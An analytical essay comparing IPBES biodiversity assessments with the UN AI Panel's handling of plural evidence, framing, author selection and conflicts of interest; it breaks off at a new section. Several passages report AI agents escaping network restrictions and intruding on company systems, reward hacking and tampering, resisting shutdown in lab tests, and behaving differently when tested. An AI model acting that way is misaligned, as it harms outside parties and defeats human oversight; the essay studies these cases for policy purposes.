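# What biodiversity assessments teach an AI risk panel about plural evidence

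## What IPBES does and what the AI panels are asked to do

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, or IPBES, is a body of member governments that commissions expert reports on the state of living nature and on what people gain or lose from it. These reports, called assessments, are structured judgements by many experts of what existing evidence shows. Their authors do no primary research, although IPBES's guide for them allows them to re-analyse data and models.

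The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (UN AI Panel) is much newer than IPBES and has a similar job. Its forty experts must tell governments every year what research shows about the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

Both bodies have to work with plural evidence, meaning evidence of different kinds, from different groups of people, that no single method can test or rank. IPBES has had to fit field surveys, economic valuations and the knowledge of Indigenous communities into one text that governments will accept. The UN AI Panel has benchmark scores, employment statistics, laboratory tests in which AI models misbehave, and arguments about events that have never happened. People in its field also disagree deeply about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. IPBES has spent more than a decade on its version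 of the problem and has written rules for it, while the UN AI Panel started without any.

### How IPBES works

IPBES grew out of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a one-off appraisal of the world's ecosystems that ran from 2001 to 2005. After years of consultation, governments formally established it in Panama City in April 2012, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026). IPBES's *Members and Observers* puts the number of founding governments at 94. Any UN member state may join, and by February 2026 IPBES had 153 members.

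In January 2026 Donald Trump announced that the United States, a founding member of IPBES, would withdraw from it and 65 other international organisations, as reported in Carbon Brief's *IPBES chair Dr David Obura* (2026). At the plenary a month later Obura still spoke of an announced "intention to withdraw", while other delegates treated the exit as done and worried about the budget. The political decision to leave is therefore clearer than the country's legal status.

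The plenary, in which every member government has a seat, sets the rules, chooses the topics and approves the reports. Non-members, UN agencies and other organisations may attend as observers. A bureau of regional representatives handles administration. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, made up of 25 experts elected by the members for three-year terms, is responsible for the scientific work.

An assessment begins with a request, usually from a government, at least six months before a plenary. In the procedure IPBES describes, the expert panel and the bureau rank the requests and estimate their feasibility and cost. The plenary then usually asks for a detailed scoping document, in which a group of experts sets out the questions, methods, chapter outline, main datasets, timetable and cost. Governments review this document paragraph by paragraph before they agree to start.

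Governments and observers next nominate experts, and the expert panel picks the authors. Drafts go through internal review, then to outside experts, then to governments and other stakeholders. Finally, in the stage IPBES calls approval and acceptance, the plenary approves the summary for policymakers line by line and accepts the long technical chapters as a whole. The summary is the short text that most officials will read.

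The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists these completed assessments:

| Plenary session | Assessments |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | Pollination and food production; scenarios and models |
| March 2018 | Four regional assessments; land degradation and restoration |
| May 2019 | Global assessment of biodiversity and ecosystem services |
| July 2022 | Sustainable use of wild species; the diverse values of nature |
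| August–September 2023 | Invasive alien species |
| December 2024 | Links between biodiversity, water, food and health; transformative change |
| February 2026 | Business and biodiversity |

The regular process takes about four years. The business assessment was the first on a fast track, and its authors answered more than 6,000 review comments and finished in a little over two years. Some participants said that the short timetable strained the experts and gave governments less opportunity to comment. The InterAcademy Partnership announced a single round of external review for the next fast-track assessment, which is on monitoring biodiversity. A second global assessment is due in 2028.

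### The UN AI Panel and its missing rules

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, established the UN AI Panel. It provides for 40 members who serve in their personal capacity for three years, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add thematic briefs. Their remit excludes military uses of AI.

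More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States objected. The Inquirer reported that the US speaker told the Assembly the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about how the UN had chosen the members.

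The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March and released a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an intergovernmental meeting in Geneva. The report covers seven domains, including AI science, human rights and governance. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the page that accompanies the *Preliminary Report*. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* describes the 2027 report as the comprehensive one.

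In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says its mandate is to "document international scientific consensus and disagreements". The reference to disagreements is important, and the Panel added it itself. The General Assembly asked for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and did not mention disagreement, so a panel that published only what its members could all accept would still meet its terms of reference.

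The members chose the more demanding reading, but they may not yet have worked out how to follow it. Their report carries a disclaimer that the content represents "a broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. Readers can infer from this that some of the forty members may disagree with something, but not which findings they disagree with or why.

Nothing in the resolution would have told them how to do better. It lists principles (independence, scientific credibility and rigour, multidisciplinarity, inclusive participation) and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest. It contains no rules for selecting evidence, reviewing drafts or approving a text, and it does not specify who should write such rules. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, puts the gap down to politics. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could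 give the Panel guidance; the Global North opposed any channel for government influence; and, unable to agree on fuller principles, governments settled for a vague text. (Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so this is close to a participant's account.)

At IPBES, the plenary wrote the rules, and governments took from April 2012 to January 2015 to complete them. On Oweke's reading, the UN AI Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must both write their rules and apply them. They had 120 days between the first meeting and the first report. UN staff cannot step in, because the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the findings need no UN approval. That independence has some advantages, but it also means that nobody outside the Panel will fix a bad procedure before the report comes out. The General Assembly can revisit the Panel's terms of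 reference at a review in 2027.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, a separate international expert report on general-purpose AI (systems that can do a wide variety of tasks), predates the UN AI Panel. It began after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, shortly before the next summit, in Seoul. According to *Will AI help or harm us?*, a news story from that week, 75 experts contributed, including a panel that 30 countries had nominated. A full edition followed in January 2025 and another in 2026.

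Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Its chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the text, and no plenary approves it. The contributors acknowledged that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", an admission that the law firm Gilbert + Tobin highlighted when it compared the exercise to climate assessment.

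Bengio now also co-chairs the UN AI Panel, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. His role in both gives the panel experience it badly needs. It also means a government that finds the same conclusion in both reports should not count it as two independent findings, especially since the panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for several of its main points.

### Four kinds of disagreement

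Experts on a panel may disagree about facts, framing, values, or what counts as evidence. These disagreements have different remedies, so it helps to know which kind a dispute involves.

Better data can settle a dispute about facts, at least in principle. The 2016 pollination assessment reported considerable laboratory evidence that neonicotinoid insecticides harm bees, but conflicting evidence of effects on managed honeybee colonies. The UN AI Panel compares two labour-market results. Among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms. In Denmark, researchers found effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the US figure covers one young age group and the Panel cites the Danish result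 without an age restriction, so part of the gap could come from whom the researchers counted. The Panel later concedes that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects, which seems the safer reading.

Framing is harder, because people can agree on every measurement and still describe what was measured differently. An ecologist writes about "ecosystem services", while an Indigenous community may speak of nature's gifts, and more data about the river or the forest won't settle which description to use. IPBES adopted a broader term, "nature's contributions to people", to cover both. It reports these contributions under 18 general categories and has a separate perspective for particular places and cultures.

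Open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, raise the same sort of difficulty. A report can describe them as a matter of sovereignty, because sensitive data stay in the country and the developer cannot cut off access, or as a matter of control, because the developer cannot monitor use and others can remove the safeguards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives both descriptions in a single paragraph, with sovereignty first and the weaker safeguards as "the flip side". Both rest on the fact that the developer gives up control on release, but a chapter will read very differently depending on which description it opens with.

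Disputes about values concern what matters and how much. At the February 2026 plenary, IPBES members argued over how far businesses are responsible for their effects on biodiversity. These members were governments rather than scientists, but the authors still needed wording they would accept. The AI example is what the UN AI Panel calls the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers can act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps find that it is too late. Two experts who assign the same probability to a disaster can still disagree about whether to wait, because one is more concerned about a needless restriction and the other about a late one.

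IPBES accepts peer-reviewed papers, grey literature (reports from outside the journals), and Indigenous and local knowledge as evidence. Indigenous and local knowledge includes the knowledge, practices and beliefs about living things and their surroundings that communities hold and pass on. Some members are uncomfortable with accepting such a broad range of evidence, and in 2026 delegates disputed even the references to citizen science.

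Arguments about AI are often about staged experiments. In laboratory tests, some AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. One researcher will see this as early evidence of loss of control, meaning that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, while another will attribute it to the test's design. Reassuring results are just as hard to use because, as the UN AI Panel notes, models may recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

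Real disputes usually mix these kinds of disagreement. Two panel members who differ on catastrophic risk may disagree about how fast AI agents will improve (a fact), whether to treat the subject as one of engineering or of corporate power (a frame), how much present benefit to give up for a lower chance of disaster (a value), and whether a theoretical argument deserves any weight when there are no cases to count (evidence). If the panel reports only that "experts disagree", a minister cannot tell which of these disagreements more research would help with.

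### Limits of the comparison

An AI panel can borrow procedures from IPBES, but some will not transfer, most obviously because they are too slow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that its makers designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the UN AI Panel's mid-2026 figures, and scores have kept rising since. IPBES's fastest assessment took longer than 16 months. If an AI panel copied IPBES's four-year process, its report would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

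Access to evidence also differs. An ecologist who doubts a published bird count can, with enough time and money, count again. Nobody outside a company can do the same with a model the company has not released. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, the companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. IPBES's guide for authors assumes that the hard part is finding, weighing and combining knowledge that people are willing to share. For AI, some of the most relevant knowledge is held by organisations that have commercial reasons not to share it.

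The worst outcomes from AI also have no precedent. Biodiversity experts who warn of more extinctions and fishery collapses can point to past ones, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. The UN AI Panel reports that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, but it cannot use past cases to estimate how likely a disaster is given that lack.

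A fourth difference is that IPBES summaries get much of their standing from governments having argued over them and agreed. The UN AI Panel has no plenary of governments, so it cannot simply adopt the steps that depend on one.

### Is an "IPCC for AI" a mistake?

IPBES was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and people often propose an "IPCC for AI". There are serious objections to the idea. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and Oweke notes that government approval there has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Participants called the December 2024 IPBES session unprecedentedly difficult. Climate scientists also had a large public literature to summarise before anyone asked them for a consensus. AI is an unsettled field in which companies hold much of the evidence, so asking for a consensus could produce either bland text or false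 confidence. The countries that matter most may also ignore the findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, opposed the UN AI Panel, and has announced its withdrawal from both the IPCC and IPBES.

Most of these objections apply to the IPCC's timetable and its approval by governments, both of which the UN AI Panel has already dropped. It reports every year, and no government can strike out a line. A panel that can set out clearly who disagrees, about what and why is more useful when a field lacks consensus. Without such a panel, governments with few experts of their own would depend largely on what companies and better-equipped states tell them.

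The reply seems right about the timetable and the approval process, though the faster timetable means less review, and the lighter approval process means less commitment from the governments that are supposed to use the result. It is right about consensus only if the Panel actually records its disagreements, which a general disclaimer does not do. It has little to offer on power, because better procedures might persuade a sceptical government that the Panel is fair but will not oblige a company to hand over its test results.

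## Setting the question and the shared framework

An assessment begins with a decision about what to assess. IPBES made much of that decision for all its reports at once in December 2013, when its plenary adopted a conceptual framework. *The IPBES Conceptual Framework* (Díaz, Demissew and colleagues, 2015) describes such a framework as "a concise summary in words or pictures of relationships between people and nature". The IPBES version is a diagram of six boxes joined by arrows, and report authors sort their findings into the boxes. Evidence that fits no box is usually missing because nobody looks for it or because the people who hold it see no reason to take part, and only rarely because it was formally rejected.

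An author who treats pollination purely as a service to farming will look for crop statistics, and can report that it is worth more than $200 billion a year to several of the world's main crops. Díaz and colleagues wanted an assessment of bees to include much more. Bees pollinate crops that people eat locally, and their honey feeds some families and gives others an income. The Yalanji people of the Australian tropical rainforest have two kinds of honey bee as totems, and base their kinship groups and classification of land on them. The Maya regard the stingless bees they keep as a gift from the gods. These facts aren't in crop databases and can't be added to the $200 billion.

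### Six boxes and their arrows

Three of the six elements below have two sets of more specific terms, one from Western science and one from other knowledge systems.

| Element | What it covers | Terms from Western science | Terms from other knowledge systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | The natural world, especially the diversity of living things | Biodiversity and ecosystems | Mother Earth; systems of life |
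| Nature's benefits to people | What people gain from nature, and also what they suffer from it | Ecosystem goods and services | Nature's gifts |
| Anthropogenic assets | Buildings, machinery, money, knowledge | | |
| Institutions, governance and other indirect drivers | Laws, property rights, treaties, customs, economic policy | | |
| Direct drivers | Immediate causes of change in nature, such as land clearance, pollution or a volcanic eruption | | |
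| Good quality of life | A fulfilled human life, however a society understands it | Human well-being | Living in harmony with nature; living well in balance and harmony with Mother Earth |

The arrows stand for influence, which Díaz and colleagues illustrate with sea fishing. Weak regulation and diesel subsidies (institutions) encourage destructive fishing (a direct driver). The fishing depletes fish populations (nature), so catches fall (benefits), which harms poor people and women most (quality of life). Where small-scale fishers catch less, people may hunt more wild mammals for meat in the forests, which harms nature again in a different place. An assessor who studied only fish and boats would miss the role of the diesel subsidies.

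In the framework, a fishing boat can go in two boxes. It is an asset when it helps bring in food and part of a direct driver when it depletes a fishery.

Institutions are at the centre of the diagram. *Between Nowhere and Everywhere* (Borie, 2016), a doctoral thesis on the early years of IPBES, reports that several participants thought nature belonged there, and that one draft put it there. The position matters because it affects what authors feel obliged to look up. *A Rosetta Stone for Nature's Benefits to People* (Díaz, Demissew and colleagues, 2015) described how the framework was expected to change the first assessment, on pollination. Recent scientific reviews had concentrated on direct drivers such as habitat change, pesticides and disease. Assessors who followed the framework would also have to examine the institutions behind those drivers. They would have to cover subsistence farming,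 which provides much of the food in some regions but is under-represented in recent case studies, and consider the trends that farmers and other practitioners had observed.

### "Ecosystem services" and "Mother Earth"

The parallel terms in the table came out of a dispute, which Borie reconstructed from interviews, documents and observation (the chapter draws on a 2015 article with Mike Hulme). "Ecosystem services" are the benefits people get from ecosystems, and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment had organised its framework around them. The first IPBES draft came from a workshop in Paris in October 2012. The organisers invited 31 experts, almost all with doctorates and most still working in research. Five of them, all with long experience of global assessments, had circulated a paper of ideas in advance.

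IPBES then put the draft online and received 27 written comments, 13 of them from states. India welcomed it and some other delegations had moderate criticisms. Bolivia rejected it, with support from fellow members of ALBA, a bloc of Latin American and Caribbean states, and proposed a framework based on Mother Earth. In that view, the Earth is a single whole that sustains all living things, includes people as an inseparable part, and has rights. A framework that describes nature by what it supplies to people starts from different premises. One participant in the Paris workshop later told Borie, "we missed out on Mother Nature completely".

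IPBES decides matters of substance by consensus, so the other governments could not outvote Bolivia. The IPBES expert panel took over the draft and called a second workshop, in Cape Town in August 2013. This time governments nominated the experts, the head of the Bolivian delegation attended, and only three of the experts from the Paris workshop returned.

Participants had been struggling to find one word or phrase for each element that would respect everybody's view of nature. The breakthrough, as Díaz and colleagues tell it in the *Rosetta Stone* article, was to let each knowledge system define the elements in its own categories. The diagram has broad headings in black that everyone should recognise, scientific terms in green, and terms from other knowledge systems in blue. (Díaz and Demissew chaired the Cape Town workshop, so this is the account of the people who brokered the deal.)

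The comparison with the Rosetta Stone is a little generous. The stone has the same decree in three scripts, whereas "ecosystem" and "Mother Earth" do not mean the same thing, and only Mother Earth has rights. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge this and call full alignment between the categories "unattainable". The diagram gives both kinds of evidence a place without anyone having to give up their view of the world. This is more modest than a translation, but it was enough for every government present to accept the diagram.

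Bolivia got its terms into the diagram because it was a state and in effect had a veto. Communities had less of a voice. Borie noted that the three people who represented Indigenous and local knowledge at Cape Town were an officer of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a researcher at an Australian research centre and an officer of the United Nations University. Borie doubted that their views of nature differed much from those of the other experts.

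### The dispute over nature's contributions to people

IPBES later changed the heading of the second box from "nature's benefits to people" to "nature's contributions to people". The new term covers all the contributions, positive and negative, of living nature to people's quality of life. The box had included harms from the start, but "benefits" is a poor description of a disease or a predator that kills livestock. Díaz, Pascual and colleagues argued for the new term in *Assessing nature's contributions to people*, published in *Science* in January 2018.

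They accepted that it looked much like the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment's definition of ecosystem services, but objected to how researchers had used that definition. Ecologists and economists already had suitable tools, so ecologists estimated the supply of each service and economists put a price on it. Other social scientists and Indigenous people found little of use to them in this work and stayed away, which narrowed it further. Over time their scepticism became opposition, partly because they feared that pricing nature would turn it into a commodity. On this account, the evidence was missing because the people who held it chose not to take part, not because any rule excluded it.

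Díaz and colleagues proposed to report contributions from two perspectives. The generalizing perspective, typical of natural science and economics, has categories meant to apply everywhere. There are 18 of them, in three groups:

- Material contributions are things that people use physically, such as food, energy or materials for ornaments.
- Nonmaterial contributions affect people's minds and relationships, as when a forest offers recreation or an animal has spiritual importance.
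- Regulating contributions maintain the conditions for the rest, as soil organisms do when they supply nutrients to plants.

The groups overlap. Food is mainly a material contribution, but Future Earth's *Not Just Commodities* points out that policies that measure it in calories and economic value miss its place in people's cultural identity. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment had put culture in a separate category, "cultural services", but in the new scheme it runs through all three groups.

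The context-specific perspective is typical of Indigenous and local knowledge and has no universal list of contributions. It may group contributions as people encounter them, for example in fishing or farming, or around a sacred tree or landscape. Díaz and colleagues thought a universal classification might be inappropriate here because many communities resist having their knowledge divided that way.

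The article gives two examples of what the approach could bring in. In the assessment of Europe and Central Asia, local people described predators that killed livestock and animals that removed carcasses or guarded flocks. Earlier national assessments had not covered how these gains and losses interact. Most of the narratives fitted the 18 categories fairly easily, and they strengthened some findings for which there was little published literature. In the pollination assessment, Indigenous and local people spoke of obligations to pollinators, and of traditional governance that depends on bees and butterflies remaining in the landscape. These accounts did not fit the 18 categories well, but they still helped to produce a message that all member governments approved, in favour of strengthening traditional governance and land tenure that protect pollinators.

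The pollination example is the more impressive of the two, but it is doubtful support for the new term. Governments approved that assessment in February 2016, almost two years before the article. The evidence had already been gathered under the 2013 framework and through direct dialogue with the people who held that evidence.

Critics responded quickly. Braat (2018), the editor-in-chief of *Ecosystem Services*, replied in *Five reasons why the Science publication "Assessing nature's contributions to people" … would not have been accepted in Ecosystem Services*. The journal had published more than 650 papers between 2012 and 2017, and by Braat's count more than half dealt with social aspects and used social science methods. Four of the 216 references in the *Science* article's supplement were to the journal. Braat also thought the term "nature's contributions to people" was redundant. People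 had long used phrases like it to explain ecosystem services to non-specialists, and researchers already called the positive and negative sides "services" and "disservices". Braat saw no evidence for the claim that policymakers would take up findings more readily under the new term, and advised readers to forget the article quickly.

A second reply, from de Groot, Costanza, Braat and colleagues, was more conciliatory. They said that the *Science* article gave an incomplete picture of how work on ecosystem services had developed, and that thousands of local studies had helped people manage nature more sustainably and inclusively. They wanted to keep both terms. They argued that the participation of 128 nations and over 1,000 scientists in IPBES showed that the older concept already brought different worldviews together. This argument is weak, because Bolivia was one of those nations and used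 its seat to object.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A breeze of perspectives in a stormy debate* (2018) reports that Peterson and colleagues also had concerns about the new wording. They feared that "nature" would draw attention away from ecosystems that people have shaped, and that the term suggests a one-way flow from nature to people. The second concern applies more to the label than to the diagram, where arrows lead back to nature through institutions and direct drivers.

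Braat was probably right that the definition was not new, but counting papers does not show that the people who had stayed away were returning. On Indigenous knowledge, Braat could point only to "a small but increasing number" of publications. CHANS Lab Views' *Ecosystem services and NCP* (2018), a reply from supporters of the new term, framed the issue better. It said that social scientists were already in the field and that the issue was "how visible and comfortable they are". It accepted continuing to use "ecosystem services" with audiences who liked that term, and using the newer term where people rejected the idea of nature as a stock of capital.

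Neuteleers, Deliege and Jacobs (2020) describe a quarrel conducted mainly through letters to journals and by not inviting colleagues, and remark that its ferocity would surprise an outsider. Much of it was about a heading. The 2013 solution had been to keep the heading plain and print the rival terms underneath. Doing the same again might have caused less offence than presenting one side's vocabulary as the next stage of the other's.

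### The UN AI Panel's first thematic brief

The UN AI Panel faced a version of this problem within seven months of its first meeting. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past their network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. On 21 September the Panel published a thematic brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

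The Panel reads the incident mainly as a case of misaligned goals, in which capable agents pursued aims that conflicted with what people intended. It explains how training can produce such aims through reward hacking, where a system earns a high score by a route its developers did not want, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the scoring itself. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Bengio says researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if its goal was misaligned, it was able to act on that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. In his view, all three conditions were met here, in a real system.

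The Panel is careful in some respects. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any.

Two weeks later Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, rejected the reading. They see the incident as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an AI agent. They argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do", because a developer that gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and leaves the rules weak should expect harmful shortcuts. Calling this a fault in the model, they say, moves the blame away from the people who built and deployed it. They prefer to rely on corporate liability, which is already available and does not depend on a contested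 story about catastrophe. They also question the Panel's choice of case because, in their view, taking an incident with agents as its first subject already assumed that agents were what made it important.

The Panel did give some space to their reading. In its press release, it calls overlooked cybersecurity "the default interpretation and immediate lesson", then describes the way training can give agents goals of their own as the "more insidious and grave concern". The brief goes further in passages that Tucker and colleagues quote. In one, the Panel attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". In another, it discusses civil liability and raises difficulties about causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to cover.

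So the Panel did not ignore the company, and Tucker and colleagues are fairer in saying that it *sidelined* liability. The Panel put the corporate choices in a note on the meaning of words such as "goal" and "cheat", which is a strange place for a main cause. Poor security practice is also a milder finding than misconduct, because a firm can overlook a precaution without being culpable. To judge whether it was culpable, one would need to know what its managers knew and decided.

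Tucker and colleagues and the Panel are closer on the mechanism than their titles suggest. An agent that takes a harmful shortcut to the goal it was given is close to what the Panel means by reward hacking. Tucker and colleagues call this a system working as built, while the Panel calls it a system that departs from what its builders intended. Both descriptions can be true, because developers may build something other than what they intended.

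They do differ about evidence. The Panel draws on text that the agents wrote while working, including their messages to each other. It says words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but also that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues object that such text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context. They have a point about "willingly", which is hard to read as shorthand for behaviour. But if what an agent writes helps predict what it does next, an investigator can use the text without taking a view on whether there is a mind behind it.

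Reports of similar incidents at other companies cannot show which side is right, because each side already counts them as support. Bengio says the incident is not an isolated observation of misaligned goals, while Tucker and colleagues see the same failures of testing and oversight across the leading AI companies.

### One incident under two frameworks

An AI agent, like the fishing boat, fits more than one category. The table below applies the IPBES method to the incident. The plain headings on the left are only illustrative, and beside each is the evidence that reading would need.

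| Shared heading | Evidence needed if the problem is misaligned goals | Evidence needed if the problem is corporate misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents did | Logs and written reasoning from many runs, to see how often agents broke rules or hid what they did | Logs that fix the order of events and show when staff could have stepped in |
| How the company trained them | What the training rewarded, and whether different training changes the behaviour | Who chose the training and the tests, and under what commercial pressure |
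| Safeguards | Whether more capable agents would get round better controls | Whether the controls met normal security standards, and whether anyone had warned that they did not |
| Institutions | How incident reporting works in other high-risk industries | Contracts, insurance and the law of negligence |
| Effects | What the same mechanism could lead to in more capable systems | What Hugging Face and its users lost, and who should pay |

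The Panel lists its sources as disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR, and wider research. These suit the middle column. The right-hand column would need budgets, internal warnings and records of who approved what, which companies seldom disclose unless a court or regulator makes them. A panel that relies on voluntary disclosure will therefore find the first reading easier to document, whichever reading is correct.

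Members of both camps could probably still sign a finding along these lines:

OpenAI decided how to train its agents, what access to give them and which controls to place around them. During training and testing, the agents intruded on OpenAI's own systems and those of another company. No human directed the individual steps, and the controls did not prevent the intrusion.

The wording leaves out "misaligned" and "misconduct" and does not depend on any view about human extinction. It is still useful to a minister because it establishes that a company's precautions failed and that some of the harm fell on outsiders. The Panel could print the two explanations underneath, each with its evidence and the names of the members who favour it.

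The IPBES framework took about fourteen months from the Paris workshop to its adoption. That is far too long for a brief on a recent incident, but a panel needs to agree on its headings only once. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University argues that the Panel will need a method it can repeat each year, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether policies are reducing the risks. Several schemes already exist. An MIT database sorts some 1,600 AI risks into seven domains, the European Union's AI Act ranks risks by severity, and a US government framework groups harms by whether they fall on people, organisations or ecosystems. An assessor using the US framework would probably classify the incident as harm to an organisation and start counting losses, and might never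 ask how the agents had been trained. IPBES's experience suggests keeping the headings fixed so that years can be compared, while allowing more than one vocabulary under each heading.

Bolivia's role is harder to copy. It objected while the framework was still a draft, and the consensus rule forced everyone else to deal with the objection. Tucker and colleagues had no such way to force a response, and published their criticism after the brief was out. The Panel has issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" and says it will post updates, so it could still invite comments on the framing and answer them in a later version.

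Some of the disagreement could also be tested by giving the same agents a legitimate way to finish the task, clear rules and a properly secured environment. If the rule-breaking largely stopped, Tucker and colleagues' account would look stronger, but if the agents kept testing the limits, the Panel's would. Neither result would settle who is liable, since OpenAI trained the agents. Only OpenAI, or an outside investigator it let in, could run the test.

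## Choosing the authors and reviewing their drafts

Once an assessment has its headings, it needs authors to write the text and other people to review it. IPBES has detailed rules for both. The UN AI Panel has written its first report but has left most of the outside review for later.

### How IPBES picks its authors

Governments and observer organisations answer a call for nominations that lists the disciplines the chapters need. Each nominee submits a CV and a conflict-of-interest form. The expert panel may have to read hundreds of applications, according to the IPBES (2025) guidance on joining it.

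The panel fills four main roles. Co-chairs are responsible for the whole report and give it 25 to 30% of their working time. Coordinating lead authors each help to run a chapter (20% of their time), and lead authors write parts of one (15%). Review editors check how the authors deal with comments, but write none of the text.

Under the procedures IPBES adopted in January 2015, organisations' nominees may fill no more than 20% of these places. The expert panel must also balance regions, genders, disciplines, scientific views and knowledge systems, and tell the plenary how far it succeeded. Indigenous authors are included through the knowledge systems criterion. If a team still has gaps, the co-chairs can propose more experts, who are then nominated retroactively.

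The cap gives governments considerable influence long before they approve any text. Researchers whose governments don't want to nominate them have to compete for the fifth of places open to other nominees. Global Strategy Lab's *Design Options for Building an Effective Independent Panel on Evidence for Action* (2025), which draws on IPBES to plan a UN panel on antimicrobial resistance, would let non-state organisations nominate people for up to a third of places.

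IPBES's list of experts for the pollination assessment includes each author's nominator. Organisations nominated 15 of the 63 co-chairs and authors, or 24%. Five of the 15 were nominated by public research bodies in Indonesia and South Africa, and if those count as government nominations, the share falls to 16%. By nationality, 24 of the 63 were from Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, 18 from Latin America, 10 from Asia, 9 from Africa and 2 from Eastern Europe. About one author in six was from Asia, where more than half of the world's people live.

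IPBES has also struggled to balance disciplines. IPBES (2017) passed on to governments a "strong recommendation" from its own bureau and expert panel to improve the disciplinary balance of that panel. IDDRI, a French policy institute, found "disciplinary gaps" in the pollination assessment and pointed out that social scientists have traditionally studied the underlying causes of biodiversity loss. The IPBES framework had put institutions at the centre of its diagram, but assessments also need people who know how to study institutions. Global Strategy Lab proposes quotas for disciplines as well as for regions and gender. The proposal seems worth copying, because a government that nominates two or three people has little reason to think about the mix of the whole team.

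### The authors from Bayer and Syngenta

The pollination assessment had two lead authors who worked for pesticide manufacturers, one for Bayer and one for Syngenta. CropLife International, the industry's trade association, nominated both. Both companies sold neonicotinoids, and the assessment had to judge, among other things, whether neonicotinoids harm bees.

In a December 2014 letter to *Nature*, *Publishing: Biodiversity reports need author rules*, Hochkirch, McGowan and Van Der Sluijs called for rules on who may write such reports. Larigauderie, the executive secretary of IPBES, replied in the same journal on 15 January 2015 in *Pollinator assessment*. The IPBES plenary was meeting in Bonn that week and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy before it closed (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *3rd Session of the IPBES Plenary*, 2015). The policy was not entirely a quick response to a scandal.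 UNEP's *Draft conflict of interest policy and procedures* (2012) was already two years old, and the expert panel had picked the pollination authors before governments had agreed on a policy.

The policy defines a conflict of interest as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage, and treats a strongly held view as a bias instead. IPBES handles bias by putting people with different views on the same team, and handles conflicts by vetting each person before appointment. Nominees declare significant and relevant interests, including jobs, investments and research funding. A nine-member committee then decides whether there is a conflict and whether the person can resolve it, for instance by selling shares or staying out of certain discussions. Someone who can't resolve it may not take part, although they can ask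 the bureau to review the decision.

Authors would have to declare a job at Syngenta on the form, but it would not automatically disqualify them. The public list shows authors' employers and nominators, but the forms are confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the person's role ends. Governments can have conflicts too. For example, one lead author on the pollination assessment worked for the Bolivian foreign ministry. Under the policy, authors should avoid approving text on a government's behalf if they helped draft it.

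Gérard Arnold later examined how the first draft had treated pesticides. According to the abstract in EGCE's *The first version of the IPBES report in question*, on a French research laboratory's website, the draft's literature review was incomplete and biased in many places, and played down the risks of neonicotinoids in particular. Outside reviewers brought the published version closer to the evidence, for example on how pesticide doses too small to kill bees can still make them worse pollinators. In Arnold's view, other key points did not change.

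This doesn't prove that the company authors slanted the draft, since each was one of at least ten authors on a chapter. It suggests that external review can fix much of a bad draft, but that an assessment shouldn't rely on it to fix everything.

### Two rounds of review, and some shortcuts

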